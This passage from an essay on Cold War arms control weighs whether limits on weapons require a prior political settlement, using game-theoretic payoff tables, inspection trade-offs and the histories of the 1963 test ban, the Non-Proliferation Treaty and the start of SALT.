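Later strategists ranked the aims differently, as Michael Krepon recounts in an essay for the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Kahn put saving money well down his list. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, thought it the most sensible of the three aims. He argued in 1976 that war between the two powers was already extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. If Brodie was right, the main gain for enemies who limit arms is a smaller defence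 budget.

Enemies did not need a treaty to limit the damage. Schelling counted as arms control both the restraints that the two sides observed in the Korean War, such as leaving certain bases alone, and the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 without a written agreement. The wartime restraints worked without negotiation when the line was simple enough for both armies to recognise, such as "no nuclear weapons" rather than "only small nuclear weapons".

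### What politics still has to supply

Although Bull was a founder of arms control, he accepted much of Morgenthau's argument. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes him as writing that arms races "arise as the result of political conflicts" and "are kept alive by them". Bull also thought that a system of arms control would neither start nor last unless certain political conditions were met, and that no technical device could determine the future course of politics.

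He did not conclude that governments had to settle their conflicts first. He argued that even if weapons do not cause wars by themselves, some kinds and some deployments make a decision to go to war more likely. A government can therefore do something useful about those weapons while the conflict continues. "Political conditions" is also a weaker requirement than a settlement, because two governments could meet it if both wanted to survive and were able to bargain.

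William Fox argues in his Daedalus essay that each side must gain more than it gives up, both to join an agreement and to stay in it. Each government judges this by its own standards, so the two sides need not want the same thing. Each should compare the agreement with the dangers of the existing arms race rather than with perfect safety.

Fox distinguished the climate of world politics from its weather. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed. He regarded these events as weather, which negotiators could wait out. The divisions of Germany, Korea and Indochina were part of the climate. Because of them, both sides would insist on keeping the forces they needed for a limited war, and any agreement would have to allow this.

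He compared a great power entering an arms agreement to an elephant on a bridge that may not hold. It moves one foot at a time, pauses between steps and wants to be able to go back. An agreement therefore needs a way out that does not leave a country defenceless, an unambiguous definition of cheating, inspection that intrudes as little as possible, and some benefit for everybody. Schelling similarly argued that if a package contains a dozen measures that each slightly favour one side or the other, the biases may largely cancel out, whereas a single measure may be too one-sided for both to sign.

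### The temptation to cheat

Schelling thought that the main thing holding an arms agreement together was each side's expectation that the other would abstain only as long as it did. Game theorists study this situation as a repeated game, in which the same two players face the same choice round after round. Suppose two rivals each decide every year whether to build more weapons or hold back. The numbers below are what a government gains in one year:

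| | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It builds | 5 | 1 |

If the two enemies played only once, each would build, because building leaves it better off whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other builds). Both would then get 1, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. If they expect to go on playing, each can hold back until the other cheats and build from then on.

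A government that cheats under this rule gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the government values later years. If it gives next year's benefits half the weight of this year's, the year after that a quarter, and so on, the weights on all the later years add up to 1. The total loss is then 2, which equals the gain. Restraint therefore holds if the weight on the next year is at least 0.5. In general, the minimum weight is the extra gain from cheating divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and from mutual building, here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

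Political conflict raises the prize for cheating, because a secret lead that would be of little use against a friendly country might decide who gets a disputed city. If the dispute raises the prize from 5 to 8, the required weight rises to (8 − 3)/(8 − 1) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The agreement is then harder to sustain, but a patient enough government will still keep it. The prize also depends on the weapon, which helps to explain why Britain and the United States could limit warships on the Great Lakes while they still disputed their border.

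Conflict can also reduce the weight each side gives to the future by making an agreement less likely to last. Suppose a government gives next year 90 percent as much weight as this year, but sees a 30 percent chance each year that a crisis will wreck the agreement whatever the government does. The effective weight is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. That is enough to deter cheating when the prize for cheating is 5, but not when it is 8.

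The founders would have added that nuclear weapons lower the payoff in the bottom-right corner of the table, where both sides build. If that race is dangerous enough to be worth 0 rather than 1 (and being cheated is worth −1), the required weight falls to 0.4 with the smaller prize and to about 0.63 with the larger. Hostility can thus raise both the temptation to cheat and the cost of an uncontrolled race. Which effect is bigger depends on the particular rivalry, and we cannot work it out from the arithmetic.

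The game also does not explain how restraint begins. If both sides are already building, neither gains by stopping alone, so the arms race is as self-sustaining as the agreement would be. Fox proposed taking small steps. Schelling suggested that a government might stop doing something and let the other side see that it would keep refraining only if they stopped too.

### What inspectors see

In the game above, a government finds out about cheating after one round, but real governments may take longer. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the cheater collects the 5 twice before the punishment starts. The required weight then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so slow detection does as much harm as the sharper political conflict did.

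The obvious remedy is inspection, but Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection is where most arms control fails. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree on the balance of forces a race would have produced and save the money. The paper asks why governments hardly ever make such deals. Economists and political scientists ask a similar question about why wars happen, since the losers could have made the same concessions without fighting.

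Coe and Vaynman's explanation is a trade-off between transparency and security. A state that promises not to arm must show its rival enough to make the promise believable. Doing so may also reveal where its bases are, how good its defences are and what it lacks. If the state can't safely reveal enough to convince its rival, no deal is possible, even though one would save both states money. In the main version of the model, only one of the two states can arm, but the main results still hold when both can.

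The same effect appears in the repeated game if inspection speeds up detection but lowers the payoff to restraint. The prize for cheating stays at 5 and mutual building at 1:

| Inspection | Payoff to restraint | Rounds before cheating comes to light | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check | 2.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Inspectors learn a good deal more | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
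| Inspectors learn so much that restraint is no better than the race | 1 | 1 | No weight is enough |

Inspection helps sustain an arms agreement when it reveals little. If it lowers the payoff from restraint below about 2.2, it makes the agreement harder to sustain.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries: the great powers between the world wars, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq is the clearest example. To look for hidden weapons, United Nations inspectors had to enter the palaces and security offices on which Saddam Hussein's survival depended. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the organisations that the inspectors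 had visited. Iraqi officials therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even if they had no weapons to hide.

The Soviet government had a similar worry in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, the plan would have given the Americans a windfall of intelligence when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was.

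If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals fail to limit arms because they cannot safely check a ratio, not because they cannot agree on one, as Morgenthau thought. Better ways of checking would then do more good than a settlement. Vaynman discussed how new technology affects the trade-off in a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. Fox had already reported a French suggestion that missile delivery systems are easier to inspect reliably than stocks of bomb material.

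But the trade-off is partly political. Letting another country learn where your missiles are is dangerous only if that country might attack them, and American officials worry little about what the British know. A political settlement would reduce both the danger of inspection and the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman have therefore done more to explain how conflict blocks agreements than to rule out conflict as the cause.

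Hostility also changes over time, as does each government's view of the other. In a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. According to the New Books Network (2026), which interviews authors, she also uses this uncertainty to explain why some agreements have intrusive inspection and others almost none. If she is right, opportunities for arms control depend on events inside each country and can arise while the dispute between them remains unresolved.

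### Arms control when it is least needed

Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. David J. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, repeats the paradox with an example. The United States could easily agree on arms limits with Britain or France, but it has no use for them. It needs limits on its adversaries, and their aims are so different from its own that they will either refuse or sign something that does the United States no good. (He is a former Pentagon official, not the historian Marc Trachtenberg.)

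He also objects that American officials talk about "stability" as though every government wanted it. China and Russia, he argues, see a stable world as one in which the United States stays on top. They are building up their forces to change that, so they will not accept limits that would prevent it. In his view, attempts to negotiate also hurt the United States, because Washington tends to delay or cancel the weapons under discussion. He cites the 1972 treaty on missile defences, after which the Soviet Union carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones. He does not object to talks, as long as nobody expects them to produce a treaty.

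A piece that the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) republished from its archive traces the mistake of treating arms competition as separate from politics to the phrase "arms race". It suggests that anyone who pictures two runners on a track will start to think experts can adjust the race with little regard to what the two countries are quarrelling about. This fairly describes some of Schelling's followers, but not Bull, and Fox devoted his whole essay to the politics.

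Jervis has more sympathy for the founders, but he makes a related objection that I think is a stronger one. He found it hard to name a single inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides would have gone back to the previous peace as soon as the fighting started. States mostly go to war over territory, dominance or ideology. The founders never worried that American bombers could destroy British ones, which suggests that vulnerable weapons are dangerous only where a political conflict already exists.

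Jervis also noticed that the founders' reasoning about the decision to strike compares the losses from attacking with the losses from being attacked, but counts continued peace as no loss. Suppose a government expects peace to ruin it, and regards its peacetime prospects as equivalent to losing 40 million people. In the earlier example, it would attack once it saw a one-in-three chance of an enemy strike, instead of 60 percent. If both sides had put their missiles in submarines, it would still hold off until it was about 92 percent sure. Political despair therefore makes war much more likely when weapons are vulnerable, but only slightly more likely when they are not. The founders can still claim a real gain, though only against wars that begin because one side expects the other to strike.

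Gray's paradox is plainly true at the extremes. Friends do not need arms control, and a government bent on conquest will not accept limits that would prevent it. Between these extremes, the paradox holds only if, as hostility rises, the difficulty of reaching an agreement grows faster than its value. That was often true of battleships. With nuclear weapons, hostility also increases the value of avoiding an accidental war, and we cannot tell in advance whether the difficulty or the value will grow faster. The strongest support for Gray comes from 1987 to 1991, when arms control made its greatest progress while the Soviet Union was changing from within.

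The historian James Cameron describes Schelling himself as unhappy with the state of the negotiations by 1985, when he published an article on them in *Foreign Affairs*. Schelling complained that negotiators now cared about the number of weapons and no longer about which kinds made a first strike tempting. Cameron wants today's leaders to make arms control part of a wider strategy of political accommodation, which is closer to Morgenthau's view.

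### Do arms races follow from disputes?

Scholars have tried to check Morgenthau's view that weapons reflect political conflict against history. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, identified thirteen races since 1840, from the naval rivalry of Britain and France to the nuclear rivalry of the United States and the Soviet Union. He held that an arms race reflects two states' disagreement about the proper balance of power between them, which is close to Morgenthau's argument about ratios. But he defined arms races as coming from conflicting purposes or "mutual fears", so he did not rule out Schelling's mechanism.

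When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added a judgement on how each race had ended. Combined with Huntington's dates, these give the following picture of the twelve races that were over by then:

| How the race ended | Number of races | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| War | 5 | 5.4 |
| Arms control | 3 | 10.7 |
| It petered out | 4 | 20 |

Huntington argued that the danger of war is greatest early in an arms race. The figures fit this claim, but they are weaker evidence than they look because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War.

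The three races that ended in arms control give Schelling's view little support. Two were the naval rivalries that the Washington and London treaties limited, and the Washington ratio came with a political bargain. The third was between Argentina and Chile, which built up their armies and navies in the 1890s while they disputed their border in the Andes. In 1899 their presidents agreed to limit further arms spending but left the border unsettled. Two years later the dispute flared up and both countries began preparing for war again. In 1902, close to exhausting their resources, they signed the Pactos de Mayo, which limited their navies and sent the remaining border questions to arbitration, and the race ended. Arms control succeeded only when it was tied to a way of settling the dispute. This strongly supports Morgenthau's view, though it is a single case from before the nuclear age.

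In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came on top of an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71, which seemed to show that arms races are extremely dangerous. Critics replied that he had counted each pair of countries in a world war as a separate case, a problem Huntington's list shares. Paul Diehl used different counting rules in 1983 and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

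Wallace and Diehl asked whether arms races lead to war. Sheryn Lee (2021), in a passage reproduced in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, observes that this research turned into a debate over how one could prove a link between arms and conflict at all. The question that matters for Morgenthau is whether disputes lead to arms races. Toby Rider studied this in 2009 and found that rivals are more likely to start an arms race when they are contesting territory.

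Rider's finding supports Morgenthau's claim that states arm because they are in conflict, but it does not establish his further claim that they cannot agree on limits until the conflict is over. Rivals may have good reason to limit their arms before they resolve the dispute that led them to arm. Bull believed that disputes cause arms races and still recommended arms control.

### Negotiating for advantage

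In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer distinguishes three reasons for limiting arms, each of which goes with a different view of why wars start. People who blame arms manufacturers, generals and a culture of militarism want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, as Schelling did, though he wrote as though both sides would negotiate for the same reason. People who blame aggressive states want to keep such states weaker than their peaceful neighbours, so they use arms control to gain an advantage. Maurer treats this last position as respectable. If some governments are more warlike than others, a treaty that restrains them may prevent a war.

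Rivals have also long used arms control proposals to seek an advantage. Huntington wrote that a disarmament proposal is usually "simply a maneuver in the arms race". The country that is ahead tends to propose a freeze, and the country that is behind tends to propose equality. Between 1912 and 1914 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, repeatedly suggested that Britain and Germany pause warship building. Britain was well ahead, and the idea did not appeal to Germany.

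The founders' theory can allow for some of this. Fox required only that each government gain in its own judgment, so one side may sign to save money and the other to slow down a rival. Maurer thinks that successful agreements usually combine several purposes in this way, and that people who disagree about arms control can back the same treaty because some expect immediate gains and others distant ones.

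An agreement is fragile if a government signs it to catch up, because that government has less reason to comply once it has caught up. Restraint can also require little sacrifice if it is well timed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one.

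## Was the 1963 test ban a first step or the result of a settlement?

For most of the 1950s, Western governments officially agreed with Morgenthau. In July 1957 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany stated in the *Berlin Declaration by the Three Western Powers and the German Federal Republic* (German History in Documents and Images, 1957) that a comprehensive disarmament agreement "presupposes a prior solution of the problem of German reunification". They would sign nothing on disarmament that might prejudice reunification. Reunification had to begin with free elections throughout Germany, and the elected government could then join NATO if it wished.

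The four governments gave Morgenthau's reason for this order: the division of Germany caused the tension. Bonn also had its own reason. It claimed to speak for all Germans, but East Germany would presumably have to sign any agreement to thin out forces in central Europe, since the agreement would cover its territory. *Divided Europe — Divided Germany* explains that even the 1957 declaration gave Chancellor Adenauer only part of what he wanted, because it allowed a first step on disarmament without talks on unity.

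Washington mostly went along. Lahti argues in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a study of American policy, that Washington had to treat the West Germans well to keep them from drifting toward neutrality. Some people in allied countries, apparently Britain and France, opposed even a small first agreement for the opposite reason. They thought it would help Germany reunite, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957).

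Tying arms control to a political settlement blocked any serious limit on armies in Europe. The plan the Western powers took to a 1959 conference with the Soviet Union would have capped American and Soviet forces at 2.5 million men each, but Time's *The Allies Ready with a Plan* describes European disarmament under it as "dependent upon political progress". A lower ceiling of 1.7 million would follow only after a peace treaty with a reunited Germany, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Germany and A-Test Ban*. Moscow could therefore get the cuts only by allowing elections that would probably end the East German state, and it refused.

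Washington at first insisted that a test ban depend on progress in disarmament generally, which in turn depended on the German question. Burr and Montford (2003) show from American records, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, that President Eisenhower agreed to drop the first condition in January 1959. This also separated the test ban from the German question. Western governments kept their position on Germany and repeated it in the 1959 plan for troop cuts, but they stopped applying it to nuclear testing, which had little to do with armies in Germany.

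### Three inspections or twenty

Governments were also under public pressure over testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice what the bomb's designers expected. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout, one of whom died. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere. Eisenhower's atomic energy officials wanted to keep testing, but he complained that they offered no prospect except an endless arms race.

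In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The test moratorium and the talks on a permanent ban began that autumn.

Underground tests were the main difficulty, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Soon after the scientists reported, new American data suggested that the Soviet Union had far more earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than they had assumed. The data were wrong, but they were so secret that no one found the mistake for several years. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND research institute, also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity.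 Hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Their figure of 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union was meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size, which implies about a hundred. Suppose inspectors chose among them at random, and the Soviet government hid five or ten tests in a year:

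| Visits a year | Who would have accepted the figure | Chance of visiting at least one of 5 secret tests | Chance with 10 secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | United States and Britain, 1960 | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | United States and Britain, early 1963 | 41% | 65% |
| 5 | Kennedy's private minimum, early 1963 | 23% | 40% |
| 3 | Soviet Union, 1960 and early 1963 | 14% | 26% |

The real odds would have been better, because intelligence would have pointed inspectors to the likeliest sites. By 1962 American research had also found fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. Five visits among 50 unexplained tremors would give about the same odds as ten among 100. Either way, the two governments' final positions differed by two visits a year, which made little difference to the chance of catching a cheat. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, since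 the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

The quarrel was partly about secrecy. Eisenhower liked inspection partly because it would put "qualified observers" inside a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security fits this case well.

The two sides nearly agreed in the spring of 1960. They had accepted the outline of a ban on everything except small underground tests, which they would suspend while scientists improved detection. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at the Paris summit in May, but the summit collapsed over the U-2 spy plane. Fox's comparison with bad weather was fair, though this interruption lasted three years. Moscow broke the moratorium in September 1961,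 and Washington followed two weeks later. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet explosion of 50 megatons.

Meanwhile, Western leaders kept proposing a partial ban. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed stopping tests in the atmosphere only, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961. In August 1962 they offered a choice between a complete ban and one that left out underground tests. Khrushchev rejected all these offers. He wanted underground tests to stop as well, but without foreign inspectors.

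In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Khrushchev then accepted inspections in principle, but talks that winter failed over how many to allow. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University that called for easing Cold War tension and a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow in July, and within two weeks the American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed to ban the tests that could be detected without inspectors.

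### What the treaty banned

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 allowed only underground tests, so each government could check the others with its own instruments. American sensors had detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. The treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests.

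Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban might even increase America's lead, because the United States was better at underground testing, which both countries continued. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only after the administration promised to maintain an active underground programme and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

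The treaty did require some sacrifice. That April the chiefs had argued that American superiority depended on testing "in all environments", and the weapons laboratories had been eager to test larger bombs in the atmosphere. The test ban narrowly meets the standard for importance set out earlier. It also ended most of the fallout, though France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

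### Why did Khrushchev change his mind?

Khrushchev could have agreed to much the same ban in 1959, 1961 or 1962, so its terms do not explain why he accepted it in 1963. Historians disagree about what had changed.

One answer is that the two governments remained enemies but had become more afraid of war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's speaker suggests that the Cuban crisis may have pushed both leaders to finish the talks. Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev still rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963, half a year after the crisis. By then the talks on a complete ban had failed, and his quarrel with China had become much worse. A Chinese delegation was attacking Soviet policy in Moscow around the time of Harriman's visit. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China, which was working on its first bomb and would refuse to sign.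 Kennedy hoped to slow the Chinese programme and had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against it, but Khrushchev was evasive. Neither leader needed an agreement about Germany to pursue any of these aims.

Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* that Germany was the main issue. On his account, which *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) largely accepts, Khrushchev threatened West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and use its new strength to challenge the division of the country. The solution was a trade in which Washington would keep West Germany non-nuclear and keep American troops there, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone, and both would live with a divided Germany. In *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), Trachtenberg writes that Kennedy was ready for this bargain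 by mid-1961, but the Soviets took his concessions as a sign of fear and held out for more. Khrushchev gave up that approach after the Cuban missile crisis. In Trachtenberg's view, the test ban was the one formal part of the resulting bargain and stood for a "whole web of understandings" that nobody wrote down.

A test ban could serve this purpose because a country that signed it would find it much harder to develop a bomb. West Germany would have had to test underground, which was more expensive. The treaty also forbids members to take part in anyone else's banned tests, which limited what Bonn could do with France. In 1954 Adenauer had pledged to his allies that West Germany would forgo the bomb, but he had made no such promise to Moscow. Some West German officials objected that the new treaty would amount to a non-nuclear pledge to countries outside the alliance. The West German ambassador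 in Moscow opposed signing because he thought only Soviet fear of a German bomb might ever persuade Moscow to allow reunification.

Most of the public argument in Bonn was about East Germany's status, because any state could join the treaty and East Germany would be a fellow member. To get round this, the negotiators let countries sign in Washington, London or Moscow, and no government had to accept a signature from a state it did not recognise. Adenauer still protested. Kennedy sent him a letter hinting that some Americans did not trust Germans either, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk promised to tell the Senate that the treaty implied no recognition. West Germany signed in all three capitals on 19 August.

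Bonn's reaction is good evidence that the treaty hurt West Germany politically, as Trachtenberg says. It is weaker evidence of a bargain, because it does not show what Moscow had agreed to in return. Lahti, who studied the American records of the talks, finds Trachtenberg's conclusions "somewhat exaggerated". She agrees that Harriman and McNamara were willing to discuss a broad European deal. Before Harriman left, State Department lawyers had also thought it possible to issue a joint statement promising to respect Germany's borders and internal division until a peace treaty, a long way from the declaration of 1957. But when Harriman and his British colleague raised access to West Berlin, the Soviet side refused to discuss it, and Soviet officials still argued that summer that Western troops had to leave the city. Washington also went on treating West Germany's nuclear status as something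 to bargain with, which would make little sense if it had already traded that status away.

Some of Lahti's evidence supports a weaker version of Trachtenberg's argument. Soviet officials indicated that they were fairly satisfied with the situation in Germany once the Berlin Wall had gone up. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet pressure on Berlin eased and Kennedy's administration felt less need for a deal over the city. The dispute had therefore cooled by 1963, though neither government had conceded.

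A cooling of this kind falls short of a settlement. Moscow had stopped pressing its demand over Berlin but had not withdrawn it, neither Washington nor Bonn recognised East Germany, and the private records do not contain the exchange of promises that Trachtenberg infers. More likely, the wall and the Cuban crisis made the dispute less dangerous, which allowed Khrushchev to sign a treaty he wanted partly for other reasons. This partly supports Morgenthau, because the treaty came only after the worst of the political crisis had passed. But in his textbook he required the two sides to agree on a distribution of power, and in 1963 they had only stopped contesting it for a while.

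It is also hard to tell whether the better mood produced the treaty or the treaty was meant to improve the mood. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) concluded in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* that the same pressures drove Moscow toward both arms control and a softer policy, and that "we cannot be certain of the exact relationship". Later historians have had many more documents, mostly American ones, and still disagree.

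### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The German question came back in the talks on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington wanted to give its allies some share in NATO's nuclear forces through a fleet of missile-armed ships with multinational crews, hoping this would reduce any West German wish for a national bomb. Moscow saw the fleet as a step toward a West German bomb. Bonn announced in December 1963 that it would consider a non-proliferation treaty only after the fleet existed.

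China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and there were signs that India might follow. Both powers worried that more nuclear states would weaken their influence and might drag them into a war. In the second half of 1966 they compromised. The Americans quietly abandoned the fleet, and the Soviets stopped asking them to renounce it in public. West Germany got a permanent seat on a committee that discussed NATO's nuclear plans. The negotiators also worded the treaty loosely enough that allied crews could keep training with American bombs under US control.

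American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam since 1965, and the Soviet Union was supplying its air defences, but the two governments still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed American ratification, and the treaty came into force in March 1970.

The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate more easily on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it mostly restricted other countries. The treaty allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and let inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants. In return, the nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament negotiations, but did not promise to conclude them. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to scrap any warheads or admit inspectors to its own plants, so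 the inspection problem that had defeated the complete test ban did not arise between them.

As Cameron recounts, many in both halves of Europe feared that the superpowers were beginning to run the world together, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hedley Bull wrote at the time that such agreements served the two powers' shared interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power". The rivals had agreed on how power was divided between the two of them and everyone else, which was much easier than agreeing on how to divide it between themselves.

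### What the two treaties did for the rivalry

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to both the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they had settled their dispute, though they reached the test ban only after the danger over Berlin had receded. The test ban is a weak counterexample to Morgenthau, since ending atmospheric tests could not change who controlled Berlin. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a stronger one, because a West German bomb might well have changed the balance in central Europe, and the two powers agreed to prevent one before either side had formally accepted Germany's borders. But neither power was limiting its own forces, so the treaty does not show that rivals can agree on a ratio between their forces.

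Both treaties lasted through the rest of the Cold War, and the reasoning about repeated games suggests why the test ban did. A government that broke it could expect others to find out within hours and would gain little, because it could legally test underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a bigger problem with countries that stayed outside it. Israel, for example, signed the test ban at once but still built a bomb. The bargain between Washington and Moscow was stable, though, because each wanted the other's allies to stay non-nuclear.

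The test ban did little to bring about a settlement. Khrushchev wanted to follow it with a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Washington would not proceed without its allies, and Bonn and Paris disliked the idea. When Rusk met Khrushchev in August 1963, both thought the chances of an understanding over Germany had improved, but Rusk saw no urgent need for one. The treaty may have helped people get used to the division of Germany, but this effect is modest and hard to measure.

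The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better claim than the test ban to being a first step. Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in October 1969 and signed it the next month, and his government began talks in Moscow within weeks. In August 1970 West Germany and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that accepted Europe's existing borders, including the one between the two German states. By signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Brandt had removed an old Soviet worry about West German nuclear weapons before the bargaining began. But accepting the borders was the larger concession, and he made it because he had concluded that refusing to recognise Germany's division was doing nothing to end it.

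## Could strategic arms talks be kept apart from other quarrels?

American and Soviet delegations opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not limited the size of the two powers' arsenals, but SALT dealt with the missiles and missile defences on which each relied for its survival. The talks went on for ten years while the two governments quarrelled over Vietnam, the Middle East and Africa, so they are a fair test of compartmentalisation, which means keeping cooperation on one issue going whatever happens on others. The opposite policy is linkage, in which a government makes progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another.

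President Lyndon Johnson tended to favour keeping arms talks separate from other disputes. In June 1967, weeks after an Arab-Israeli war and while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and proposed limits on missiles and missile defences. In July 1968 he announced that talks would begin. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see him that August, Johnson quickly made time because he thought Dobrynin wanted to set a date for a summit. Dobrynin instead told him that the Soviet army was invading Czechoslovakia, and the talks never opened.

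The invasion of Czechoslovakia did not affect how many missiles either side needed, but it postponed the talks by fifteen months, which probably did some harm. Four days before the invasion, the United States had first flight-tested missiles carrying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each hit a separate target. A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest before the tests had gone far, but by the time the delegations met, the Americans were months away from deploying them.

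### What Nixon asked for

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and dropped Johnson's approach. His letter of 4 February to the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, appears in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Nixon wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not last long together. He thought scientific exchanges might be insulated from political quarrels, but missile talks could not. He would time the missile talks partly by progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and he wanted to keep open the option of holding no talks.

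Two days later his adviser Henry Kissinger explained the policy to reporters by recounting the argument between Morgenthau's school and Schelling's. In the 1950s, he said, people had held that a political settlement must come first. The arms control school had then treated weapons as a nearly separate problem, and ten years of negotiation had produced some successes while both arsenals and tension grew. Nixon wanted "enough movement" on political issues, short of a full settlement, to show that arms talks were not a "safety valve" that made conflict safer to pursue.

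The Nixon administration did not say how much progress on other disputes would be enough for arms talks. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon talking points for his first meeting with Dobrynin on 17 February. Nixon was to say that there were no preconditions, but that arms talks could not be useful "while major crises fester". On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Dobrynin meeting quotes Malcolm Toon, an American diplomat, who thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant and might suspect a return to Eisenhower's condition about Germany.

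Nixon and Kissinger had three main requests. They wanted calm in Berlin, where the West German parliament was about to elect a president over Soviet objections, and help with a Middle East settlement. Above all, they wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam to compromise, since Nixon believed 85 percent of its weapons came from the Soviet Union.

The Americans got the calm they wanted in Berlin, where the election passed without a serious crisis, but very little else. Dobrynin's July report to Moscow, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (1969), describes Kissinger complaining that the Soviet Union had become less active in the Paris talks and was leaving them to Hanoi. Dobrynin replied with the standard Soviet position on Vietnam. Cameron notes that bombing, operations in Cambodia and even a secret alert of American nuclear forces also "produced little". The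 missile talks opened despite the lack of much progress on Vietnam.

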